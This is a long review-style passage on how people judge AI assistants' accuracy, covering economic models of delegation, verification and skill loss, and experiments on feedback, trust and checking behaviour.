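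This is hard to call a mistake, because every diagnosis the students saw in training was correct, and a faulty alarm is only weak evidence of faulty diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that people can trust one function of a machine and distrust another. They conclude that training has to include a failure of each function that people might rely on too much.

A lack of checking doesn't explain all of the errors, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that disproved it. They may have decided to believe the aid over the readings, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues describe both possibilities. In the second case, the students resemble the seaweed farmers, who had the relevant evidence in front of them but didn't use it.

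This was a small experiment, and the test came right after the training, so it can't show how long the extra vigilance lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice doesn't stop people from monitoring a machine too little, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent them from being swayed by its bad advice. The first conclusion is consistent with the Berlin results, because people who practise with a machine that works see no failures. The second fits the students who met silent faults in training and still followed a false diagnosis. Seeing failures made some errors much rarer but didn't reduce others.

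### Why a commute is easy to learn from

A commuter learns within an hour how long a new route takes, and the difference between routes can be large compared with the usual variation. If the whole average gain from the strike went to the roughly 5% of commuters who switched, each of them saved nearly seven minutes per trip. If journey times on each route varied from day to day with a standard deviation of three minutes, a commuter who tried each route twice and picked the one with the lower average would choose the faster route about 99% of the time.

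Suppose instead that someone who writes briefing notes with an AI assistant has to write some without it. The notes differ in difficulty, so suppose the time they take has a standard deviation of an hour, and that the assistant saves half an hour per note on average. After writing two notes with the assistant and two without, she would correctly judge which way was faster only about 69% of the time. She would need about 40 notes of each kind to do as well as the commuter. Quality would be harder to judge than speed, because she can time herself but may never find out whether the notes are any good.

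Like Anna, she would learn nothing directly about how often the assistant is wrong, because the first condition isn't met. The strike made commuters try the routes they had misjudged, but an AI-free task doesn't make her check the assistant's work. If the strike had instead kept commuters at home for two days, they might have learned a lot about working from home, but nothing about the other routes to the office.

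Forcing her to check would meet the first condition but not necessarily the others. She can see that an answer is wrong only if she knows the subject or has a reliable source to compare it with. If she corrects the assistant's drafts as she goes, the finished notes won't show the errors, just as a harvested line of seaweed doesn't show how big the original pods were. Unless she keeps a count, she may finish the month with little idea of how many errors there were. She may also be watching for the wrong sign, a little like the farmers with blankets on their tractors. People have long experience of judging each other's work, and a colleague's careless prose is often a sign of careless facts, but an assistant can write smoothly and still be wrong.

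If the Berlin results carry over, what she learns may also be narrow. If she catches the assistant inventing a quotation, she might start checking quotations but still trust its arithmetic, with no evidence of whether that trust is justified.

Larcom and colleagues point out, in a passage that Ormerod quotes, that many decisions are more complex and less repetitive than a commute, so bad habits may be even more common elsewhere. That seems right, but these features also make it harder to learn from a forced change. Commuters travelled the same route every morning, could time the trip, and were free to go back and compare, yet only a small minority found a better route to work through the strike.

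## How overrating a tool lowers checking and practice

People who overrate an AI assistant can end up checking and practising too little, because they base both decisions on how reliable they think it is. Several models published in 2026 show how this happens. In some of them, people who know exactly how good the tool is also skip checks and lose skills.

### Checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and accept the output, or hand it to an AI and check the output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task, which takes as much effort as doing it herself from the start and may still fail. Checking harder exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns.

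In their standard example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14. Suppose she is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. If she hands over a task, she loses 1.4 on average because the AI's success rate is ten percentage points lower than hers, but she saves the effort of doing it. She should therefore hand over any task that would take more than 1.4 worth of effort.

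Suppose she thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, so she estimates the loss at 0.7 instead of 1.4. If each task takes effort worth 1, she hands them all over, expecting to gain 0.3 on each, but loses 0.4. An error of five percentage points has moved her from doing all the work to doing none of it and checking nothing. If she instead thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, she keeps doing tasks that take effort worth 2, although handing them over would gain her 0.6 each.

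The switch is abrupt because each task she hands over in this model brings the same gain or loss as the one before. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as a worker hands over more, some workers hand over only part of their work.

People who are good at checking adjust more gradually to how reliable they think the AI is. Like Anna, they weigh the effort of a check against the errors it should catch, but they can also choose how hard to look. Take a worker whose tasks each require 2 units of effort and who can find half of the AI's errors by putting 1 unit into checking. If she knows the AI is right 65% of the time, her best choice is to put in 0.72 units, which finds 42% of the errors. If she believes it is right 70% of the time, she puts in 0.60 and finds 37%. If she believes 60%, she puts in 0.84 and finds 46%.

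Workers in this model can also check less than their employer would like without being wrong about anything. In the same example, turning a failure into a success is worth 26 to the employer, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A poor checker who knows the AI's accuracy exactly, and whose tasks each take 1.5 worth of effort, gains 0.1 by handing each one to the AI, while her employer loses 2.15. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. Telling her the AI's true accuracy would not help, because she already knows it.

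Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. They infer that the clinician caught and could correct about 9% of the AI's errors, but that figure rests on a difference of one case, so it does little more than illustrate the method.

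### Practice

The value of practice also depends on how often the AI fails.

Clare translates short documents with an AI assistant. She earns £10 for each correct translation and nothing for a wrong one. When she notices a wrong one, she redoes it herself and gets it right half the time. Some practice now would cost her £30 in lost earnings and raise her success rate to 80% for the next 100 documents.

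Practice raises Clare's earnings only when the assistant fails and she notices. Suppose at first that she notices every failure. Practice then adds an average of £3 to her earnings from each failure (0.3 × £10). She believes the assistant is right 95% of the time, so she expects five failures in 100 tasks, values practice at £15 and skips it because it costs £30. If the assistant is actually right 80% of the time, it will fail 20 times and practice would be worth £60, so skipping it loses her £30. Practice would break even if the assistant were right 90% of the time.

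Practice is also worth more to Clare if she checks the assistant's work. If she checks nothing and learns of only a quarter of the failures in time to fix them, practice is worth £15 at the assistant's true accuracy, so she would be right to skip it even if she corrected her estimate. If she checks and catches 80%, it is worth £48. Overrating the assistant therefore discourages practice both because Clare expects few failures and because, without checking, she has no chance to use her skill on most of the failures that occur.

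Practice may also make her better at noticing errors. If she catches a quarter of the 20 failures and fixes half of those, she earns £25 from them. If practice led her to catch half of the failures and fix 80% of those, she would earn £80. Practice would then be worth £55 to her, even though she caught few errors before.

### Reliance and skill over time

Clare makes one decision about practice, but most users decide again with every task, and each decision affects their skill on the next. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) follow a learner who faces many similar tasks, doing some alone and handing others to an AI. The learner's skill grows when they do tasks alone and decays when they hand them over. They hand over more tasks when the AI seems to do better than they do, and fewer when it seems to do worse.

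Write s for the learner's skill, h for the share of tasks they hand over and a for the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. The two rules of change are:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − h)(1 − s) − d × h × s]

dh/dt = k × h(1 − h) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The first bracket compares learning on the tasks done alone with forgetting on the rest, where d is the strength of forgetting. The second compares the learner's average loss of quality with the AI's, and k is how fast habits respond. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

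Depending on where they start, almost every learner ends up either fully skilled and using no AI, or unskilled and handing every task to it. Both outcomes are stable, as Anna's two habits were, but here skill sustains them instead of evidence.

A learner who overrates the AI uses too high a value for its skill, a, when deciding how much to hand over. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and forgetting has a strength of 2, the default values in Huang and Vishnoi. A learner with a skill of 0.6 who hands over 30% of tasks is better than the AI. If they know this, they gradually hand over less and end up fully skilled. If they think the AI's skill is 0.7, they hand over more, lose skill, and end up depending entirely on an AI that was worse than they were at the start.

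Overrating the AI can lower the tipping point substantially. For a learner whose skill equals the AI's, the tipping point is (1 − a)/(1 − a + d × a), which is a third of tasks handed over when a is 0.5. For someone who believes that a is 0.7, and whose own skill is 0.7, it is only 18%. An AI that really was better would lower the tipping point in the same way, but it would at least do better work for the people who came to depend on it.

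The model exaggerates in some respects. Few people forget a skill completely, and learners who hand everything over to the AI keep some skill when Huang and Vishnoi let them learn from reading its output. Huang and Vishnoi chose the equations because they could solve them, and did not fit them to people's behaviour. In the model, a learner who overrates the AI also never revises that opinion, however much work they see. Such an opinion might last for the reasons given in earlier sections, but a user who gets clear feedback on every task would probably revise it.

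### When the tool improves

Qi and Wang (2026) show in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that improving an AI tool can make the problem worse before the tool becomes as good as its users think.

In the model, a worker sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it, and decides how long to spend reviewing and correcting the result. A longer review fixes more failures but leaves time for fewer projects. If she reviews for time t, the chance that a project still fails is the AI's failure rate times e^(−t). The worker knows how large or advanced the AI is but may misjudge how much this helps with her kind of work, so her error can grow as the AI improves.

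Suppose each project takes four hours to set up, and an hour of review fixes 63% of failures. The table shows how many projects three workers each complete successfully in 100 hours. The second worker overrates the AI, believing it is right 56% of the time when the true figure is 30%, and 80% of the time when the true figure is 50%. The third underrates it by the same factor, believing it is right 26% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

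| | No AI | AI right 30% | AI right 50% | AI right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the AI correctly | 14.4 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Overrates the AI | 14.4 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Underrates the AI | 14.4 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 18.3 |

When the AI goes from being right 30% of the time to 50%, the worker who overrates it stops reviewing its work. She finishes more projects, but so many fail that her successes drop by 15%, below what she would have had without AI. Once the AI is right 80% of the time, reviewing is no longer worth the time for anyone in this example, so her mistake no longer matters. The worker who underrates the AI wastes some time on reviews but gains from every improvement.

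Qi and Wang prove that if a worker overrates the AI by a large enough factor, output will fall as the AI improves over some range. They doubt that experience will always correct her overestimate, partly because new models may arrive before she has learned how good the old ones were.

In their model, a worker with correct beliefs never loses from a better AI. This result assumes that she cares only about output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies people who weigh output against effort. If the AI's good answers get better but it fails as often as before, these people may work less hard, and their output suffers when the AI fails. Average output can then fall even though they know the failure rate, depending on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish. A drop in output after an upgrade therefore doesn't by itself show that staff overrate the new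 version.

### Rarer failures and the practice needed to keep a skill

A more reliable AI also gives people fewer occasions to work without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but sometimes fails, leaving them to take over. The firm decides how much work to route through an employee rather than leave to the AI alone. Involving the employee lowers output today but preserves a skill that the firm will want when the AI fails.

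Employees lose skill on the share of work that the AI does alone. They gain skill on the share they take part in, but only to the extent that the AI sometimes fails and makes them do the task themselves. Let p be the AI's failure rate, f the rate of learning and g the rate of erosion. If an employee takes part in a share h of the work, learning is proportional to f × p × h and erosion to g × (1 − h). The two balance when

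minimum share = g / (f × p + g)

With f = 0.5 and g = 0.1, an employee has to take part in at least half of the work to keep their skill constant if the AI fails 20% of the time, 80% if it fails 5% of the time, and 95% if it fails 1% of the time.

Someone who thinks the AI fails 5% of the time when it really fails 20% will think that keeping the skill takes 80% of the work when half is enough, and that they will use the skill a quarter as often as they really will. Singh and colleagues also prove that a firm expecting fewer failures aims for a lower level of skill, so an employer who overrates a tool may cut back its employees' practice even if the employees would rather continue it. Competition for staff can counteract this, because people who can change jobs prefer employers that help them build skills.

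The formula depends heavily on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most when the AI usually works but sometimes fails, and they list other possibilities. If people learned from watching a working AI and needed no failures, the minimum share would be g/(f + g), about 17% in this example, however reliable the AI was. If they learned a fixed amount from taking part and more from failures, the share would still rise as failures became rarer, but from a lower level.

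AI-free tasks can give employees the practice they no longer get when the AI is reliable. Suppose the AI fails on 5% of tasks and the firm withholds it on 16% of the rest. Employees then work without it about 20% of the time, and the minimum share falls back to a half. This assumes that employees learn as much from a planned absence as from a real failure. That may well be true for skills like translating a document or reading an X-ray, but a real failure also gives them practice in noticing that something has gone wrong, which they don't get if they know in advance that the AI is off.

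### Knowing better and using it anyway

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) explains how people can lose practice even without mistaken beliefs. It describes a junior researcher who knows how often the AI succeeds and what she would gain by learning to work without it. She may still use it, because quick results are tempting and resisting them takes self-control.

In each period she chooses between a short project, which brings an immediate reward, and a long one, which brings a larger reward later. While she is unskilled, she succeeds more often with the AI, but she learns only by working without it. Once skilled, she always succeeds and no longer needs the AI. Turning down an immediate reward causes psychological strain, which rises with the square of that reward. Having the AI available increases this strain even if she never uses it, because it increases the immediate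 reward she turns down.

Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the AI. A success is worth 1 on a short project and 2 on a long one, after allowing for the wait. She values each period three-quarters as much as the one before, and self-control costs her half the square of the payoff she gives up. Choosing a long project costs her 0.08 in self-control when she has no AI and 0.32 when she has one. Her average payoff per period, giving more weight to earlier periods, is:

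| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| AI available: she has it do her long projects and never learns | 1.280 |
| AI available: she resists it and learns | 1.245 |
| No AI available: she learns | 1.305 |

She uses the AI, stays unskilled, and is worse off by her own standards than if the AI didn't exist. If self-control took her no effort, she would get 1.7 from learning and 1.6 from using the AI, so she would learn.

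Fudenberg and Levine call this case "blowing off" and describe three other effects that an available AI can have:

| Effect | What she does without AI | What she does when AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | Long projects, by herself | Long projects, using AI |
| Discouragement | Long projects, by herself | Short projects, using AI |
| Reversal | Long projects, by herself | A short project, by herself |
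| Encouragement | Long projects, by herself, but stays unskilled | Works by herself and becomes skilled |

If self-control took the researcher three times as much effort, she would be discouraged, giving up long projects and having the AI do short ones. If she also cared more about the future, valuing each period at 90% of the one before, she would show reversal. She would refuse the AI in order to learn, but resisting it would take so much self-control that she couldn't also take on a long project. Fudenberg and Levine point out that reversal can't occur if the effort of self-control rises in proportion to the payoff she turns down, because the AI then makes her other two options worse by the same amount.

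In the encouragement case, AI leads someone to learn a skill she would otherwise avoid. Without AI, she stays unskilled because skill would guarantee her a quick success, which would be harder to turn down. AI offers quick successes to unskilled people too, so staying unskilled no longer protects her from temptation, and she may as well learn. Suppose long projects are worth 5, self-control reduces her payoff by 5.5 times the square of the payoff she gives up, and she values each period at 90% of the one before. AI then makes her skilled but lowers her average payoff from 1.12 to 0.85. Probably few people avoid learning for this reason, but the example shows that someone can become more skilled and still be worse off.

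In interviews reported in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students often said that they kept using AI even though they felt guilty or worried about what it was doing to their learning. Several felt powerless to stop, and some compared it to addiction. Interviews can't show how common this is, and a student may both overrate the AI's answers and find them hard to resist. But telling these students again that AI harms their learning would probably achieve little, because they already believed it.

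People may also lose skills even when they judge a tool's reliability correctly and have perfect self-control. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much a worker uses AI, knowing that a worker who uses it half the time will end up with half of their potential skill. The decision-maker may accept this loss if the gains come early enough, even though the worker ends up less productive than before. The choice becomes a trap when a manager who cares mainly about the next few months makes it for a worker with a long career ahead.

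### An AI-free rule as a commitment

A rule that makes people do some tasks without AI can help them gain or keep skill (a practice effect) and change what they believe (an information effect). Anna's month without her assistant gave her no information about how often it was wrong, but a rule can have a practice effect on people even if their beliefs don't change.

If Clare's agency makes her practise, she loses £30 and gains £60, assuming she notices every failure. This is true even if she still believes her assistant is right 95% of the time and thinks the practice wastes an afternoon. If she notices only a quarter of the failures, and practice doesn't help her notice more, she still loses £30 but gains only £15, which leaves her £15 worse off. So a rule that makes people practise may do little good if they go back to accepting whatever the AI produces.

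For the junior researcher, the rule is a commitment device, a way to bind their future self to a decision they make now. *SwitchTube* (2026) gives the example of someone who decides to spend only half an hour a day on Facebook and installs software that locks them out after that. Such tools have to be strict to work, but some, such as the iPhone's time limits, are easy to override.

Strictness matters even more in Fudenberg and Levine's model, where resisting an available AI lowers the researcher's payoff. If her supervisor forbids her to use AI but leaves it on her computer, and she obeys, her payoff is 1.245, compared with 1.280 under no rule. If the supervisor removes the AI until she has learned the work, her payoff is 1.305. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, under which beginners would get AI only after building some skill.

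Clare and the researcher both practise too little, Clare because she overrates the AI and the researcher because she finds it hard to resist. An observer who saw only how little they practised couldn't tell which cause applied to whom. An experiment could separate the causes by telling a random half of users the AI's true error rate on their own kind of work. If users practise too little because they overrate the AI, the informed half should practise more than the rest, as Clare would if she learned that practice was worth £60. The researcher already knows the error rate, so being told it wouldn't change how much she practises.

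The experimenters could then let everyone choose to lock themselves out of the AI for some of next month's tasks. The researcher should accept, and might pay for the lock. Clare would see no reason to accept if nobody has told her the error rate. Someone who has knowingly traded skill for output, as in Caosun and Aral's model, should ignore the error rate and refuse the lock.

Refusing the lock would be weaker evidence than accepting it, because people who overestimate their own willpower would refuse it too. Users might also disbelieve the error rate, so the experimenters would have to ask them to estimate the AI's accuracy before and after showing it to them. If their estimates became more accurate but they practised no more than before, overrating the AI was probably not what had been stopping them.

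## What users learn about AI accuracy with and without feedback

Users are rarely told how often their AI assistant is wrong on their kind of work, so they have to judge from the answers they get. Whether they can do this depends a good deal on outcome feedback. In four experiments published in November 2026, Jones and colleagues gave people AI advisers that were always right, right half the time or always wrong, and measured how much the advisers' accuracy affected whether people followed their advice.

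### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, by choosing between two options and rating their confidence. The questions were so hard that students got only about half right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had warned them that the chatbot might be wrong. The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

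The cleanest comparison comes from an experiment with 420 students, about half of whom talked to the chatbot while the rest saw only a one-line hint. A random half of the students learned the right answer after each question. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot had to talk them out of a right answer. This is how often it succeeded:

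| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the chatbot with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, since chance could easily produce the gap between 38% and 48%.

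Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept the good adviser's first mistake. Accepting it may have been sensible. A student who gets half of these questions wrong, and has just watched the chatbot answer four out of four correctly, has good reason to defer to it even when she feels sure.

In an experiment with 123 students, all of whom got feedback, 95% followed a chatbot that had always been right, 80% followed one that had been right half the time, and 61% followed one that had been wrong all four times. Students rated that last chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Among 128 students who got no feedback, the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. People were easier to sway on questions they were unsure about.

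In the remaining experiment, 263 adults from an online panel made decisions with advice from either GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, or another participant. Everyone got feedback. GPT-5's advice changed people's minds 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it rather than gain it. If so, a lack of feedback does the most harm to people whose assistant is bad at what they ask of it, because they overrate it the most.

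### Resisting a false claim without distrusting the adviser

Students who got no feedback could partly tell when the chatbot was right. When it contradicted them in the first four conversations of the 420-student experiment, 81% switched if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They seem to have judged by its arguments, because students who saw a one-line hint were about as likely to accept a wrong one as a right one. Yet those who had resisted false claims were no warier of the chatbot afterwards. On the fifth question, they followed the always-wrong chatbot as readily as others followed the always-right one.

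Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. That caution would have been reasonable, because a disagreement with the chatbot was poor evidence that it had erred. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The design also kept students from judging the chatbot by how often it agreed with them, a clue that people often have. Each student had got two of the first four questions right and two wrong, and had been confident about all four. An always-right chatbot and an always-wrong one would therefore each agree with her twice and contradict her twice, though on opposite questions. Unless somebody told her the answers, she could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments. An accountant who is right about tax 98% of the time is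 in a better position, because when the assistant contradicts her on tax, it is almost always wrong. The experiments probably overstate how little experts learn without feedback in their own field, though they may be a fair guide to what happens when people ask about things they don't know.

Participants also learned a little more than their choices showed. Among the 128 students without feedback, those who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated how often it said incorrect things at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. They still followed it just as often, so acceptance rates alone would not have shown this difference.

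Participants had only five short conversations, far less experience than months of daily use. They earned nothing for right answers, and the researchers instructed the models to argue for an assigned side whether or not it was true. An ordinary assistant's errors are mostly accidental and scattered among many correct answers. Users would see fewer errors, which could make learning harder, but the errors might also be easier to spot if the assistant doesn't argue for them. More time might help too, although students without feedback showed no general tendency to adjust their reliance as the conversations went on.

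### Seeing the results and drawing the wrong conclusion

Feedback can fail if people misunderstand what an AI's successes imply about its other work. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 maths problems from an international school test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that many people failed than the others.

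Another 911 people then predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, predictions of success fell by about 6.5 points for the person and about three points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all. Participants also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

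People who reason this way treat an AI like a pupil with a single level of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such users will never settle on giving one of two kinds of task to the AI and the other to people, even if that split would work best. Formally, the split is never a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

An example with success rates from their experiment shows why. Suppose David has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. People succeed at 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeds at 66% of each. David should give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI. But he assumes that the AI's odds of success are the same multiple of a person's odds on every task.

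If David starts with the right split, he sees the AI succeed at 66% of the hard tasks, where its odds of success are 6.5 times a person's. He assumes the same multiple applies to the easy tasks, infers that the AI would succeed at 96% of them, and hands those over too. He is surprised when it succeeds at only 66%. The multiple that best fits both results is about 2.5, which predicts 90% on the easy tasks and 42% on the hard ones. Both predictions are far from the actual 66%, but David still thinks the AI beats people at everything, so he keeps giving it both kinds of task. If he had started by giving the AI nothing, he would have seen no results from it and could have kept a low opinion of it indefinitely.

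Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 such choices, 30 for each kind of task, and told them after each one whether the person or AI they picked had succeeded. For about half the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers. For the rest, it was a "black box" with no human features. Everyone then chose once more for a final set of 20 tasks. In the human-like version, 34% of participants gave all the tasks to the AI and 55% chose the best split. In the black-box version, 15% gave all the tasks to the AI and 73% chose the best split.

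Some of these mistakes were probably due to bad luck. Even someone who divided the easy tasks evenly between people and the AI would have seen the AI do better about one time in six. This kind of luck affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but the size of that difference is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. Participants also had little to push them towards the right answer, because giving everything to the AI produced 13.2 successes in 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split.

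ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its scores don't show how today's models perform. But the experiments study how people draw conclusions, and a new model doesn't change that. How much harm it does to picture AI as a pupil, who finds easy questions easier than hard ones, will depend on the model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini did very well on short factual questions and badly on very hard academic ones, much as someone with that picture would expect. The picture misleads people when a model fails at something easy, or when it does well at something hard and they then trust it with everything else.

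### Slow learning and beliefs that carry over

People can also learn from feedback too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three kinds of task, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whatever they chose, they then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

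The estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. To calculate the implied change, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would think after one right or one wrong answer, which shows how firmly they held their opinion. If someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, one wrong answer should lower her estimate by about six points. A typical participant would have lowered it by about three.

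Beliefs also carried over from one kind of task to the next. If one participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about three or four points higher at the start of the next. So someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 80% would expect the AI to do 12 to 16 points better on grammar than someone who finished with an estimate of 40%.

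Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But participants couldn't have known that, and some carry-over makes sense with real assistants, since a better model tends to be better at many things. It becomes a problem when somebody uses an assistant mostly for work it does well and occasionally for work it does badly. The user then has only a few bad answers with which to correct a high opinion formed on other tasks.

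*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, re-examined the "half speed" result. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67% of the rounds. When they did change it, they changed it by almost as much as Bayes' rule implied, and they were more likely to do so after a surprise, such as a wrong answer from an AI they rated highly. The "half speed" figure is therefore an average of many rounds with no change and fewer rounds with large changes. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a participant learned nothing, though, because people may round their estimates, ignore small changes or get tired of being asked.

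Some participants never changed their estimate in any of the 30 rounds. By the end of each task, their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else. Even 21 points is a large error given that participants got immediate, complete and truthful feedback. The script hit its target rates exactly, so anyone who tallied the right and wrong answers would have finished each task with the correct figure, but most participants did worse than that.

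### What people say about checking

Outside experiments, people usually have to find the right answer themselves. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least some of the time, 13% always, and 24% rarely or never.

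These are people's own accounts, and some may have claimed to check because it sounds responsible. Even so, most users know that AI makes mistakes. The survey doesn't show whether they know how often, because it didn't compare anyone's estimate with a measured error rate.

Several people said they had learned to check after catching mistakes, such as references that didn't exist. Others had checked at first, then stopped as they came to trust the AI. Some of those who stopped may have been right to, if their checks were good and found little. Others may be like the users in Anna's position who happen to get ten clean checks in a row. A third group skipped checks because they used AI only for fun, or because they wanted a quick answer and checking was "an extra step". Better information about accuracy might not change what this group does.

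About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach misses errors that look fine. It may also lead people to overestimate the assistant's accuracy. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and only six of those look odd, someone who checks only the odd-looking answers and, like Anna, counts the rest as correct will think the assistant is right at least 94% of the time.

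Researchers know little about whether people doubt and check an AI's answers before acting on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to how people treat wrong answers from AI advisers provided by companies, hospitals and other organisations. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Of the 18 studies it lists, nearly all examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

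This gap matters because different failures can look the same from outside. A customer who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not bothered to check, or may have checked and missed the mistake. She clearly overrated the chatbot only in the first case. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects. One would expect this if most people already know that it can, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues suggests.

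Very few studies follow the same setting over time. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026) questioned students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. People remained confident that ChatGPT's solutions to maths problems were right but became less confident that they could prove it. In the last round, 48% of answers to the hardest problem were correct, while confidence in ChatGPT's solution was 35 percentage points higher.

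That combination would be worrying if confirmed, but the evidence is weak. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left during the study. There was no comparison group or statistical test. Participants rated ChatGPT's solution only if they had used it, so the gap may compare some participants' beliefs with the accuracy of the whole group. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), the companion report on the last round, gives the largest gap as 81 points. The two figures come from the same 23 people but differ so much that neither seems to deserve much weight.

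### Learning from errors that surface

Programmers get more feedback than most users because faulty code often fails to run. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who treated the AI's suggestions as drafts and hesitated to trust them without outside confirmation. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over six months and found that working out how far to trust the assistant remained part of the job. One developer would ask the AI a question but wouldn't trust the answer enough "to hang my reputation on it", and always looked for a second source.

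Security is different, because a program with a security hole can run normally until somebody attacks it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which examines how developers use coding assistants in their everyday work, notes that developers trust the assistants on security despite having little evidence that they are competent at it. We would expect this if trust responds to the errors developers see. A developer can learn to judge accurately how often an assistant writes code that crashes, while still badly misjudging how often it writes code that leaks data.

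Lawyers, by contrast, have received feedback on invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing AI-written documents that cited nonexistent cases. A judge or an opponent can look up any citation, so these errors have a good chance of being caught. But if the AI also wrote a weak argument in the same document, the lawyer may lose and blame the judge rather than the AI.

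The best evidence that people learn from visible errors comes from a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams, who played 24 matches alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and bar it from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, an AI buzzed in early and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

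Teams muted an AI less when it had been doing well, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of their decisions. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. Those eight got 79% of the gain available to a team that knew every question and every AI answer in advance.

However, teams muted the AI later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, often after it had lost them points, and too early in 18%. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, though waiting can be wise when a team has seen only a few answers.

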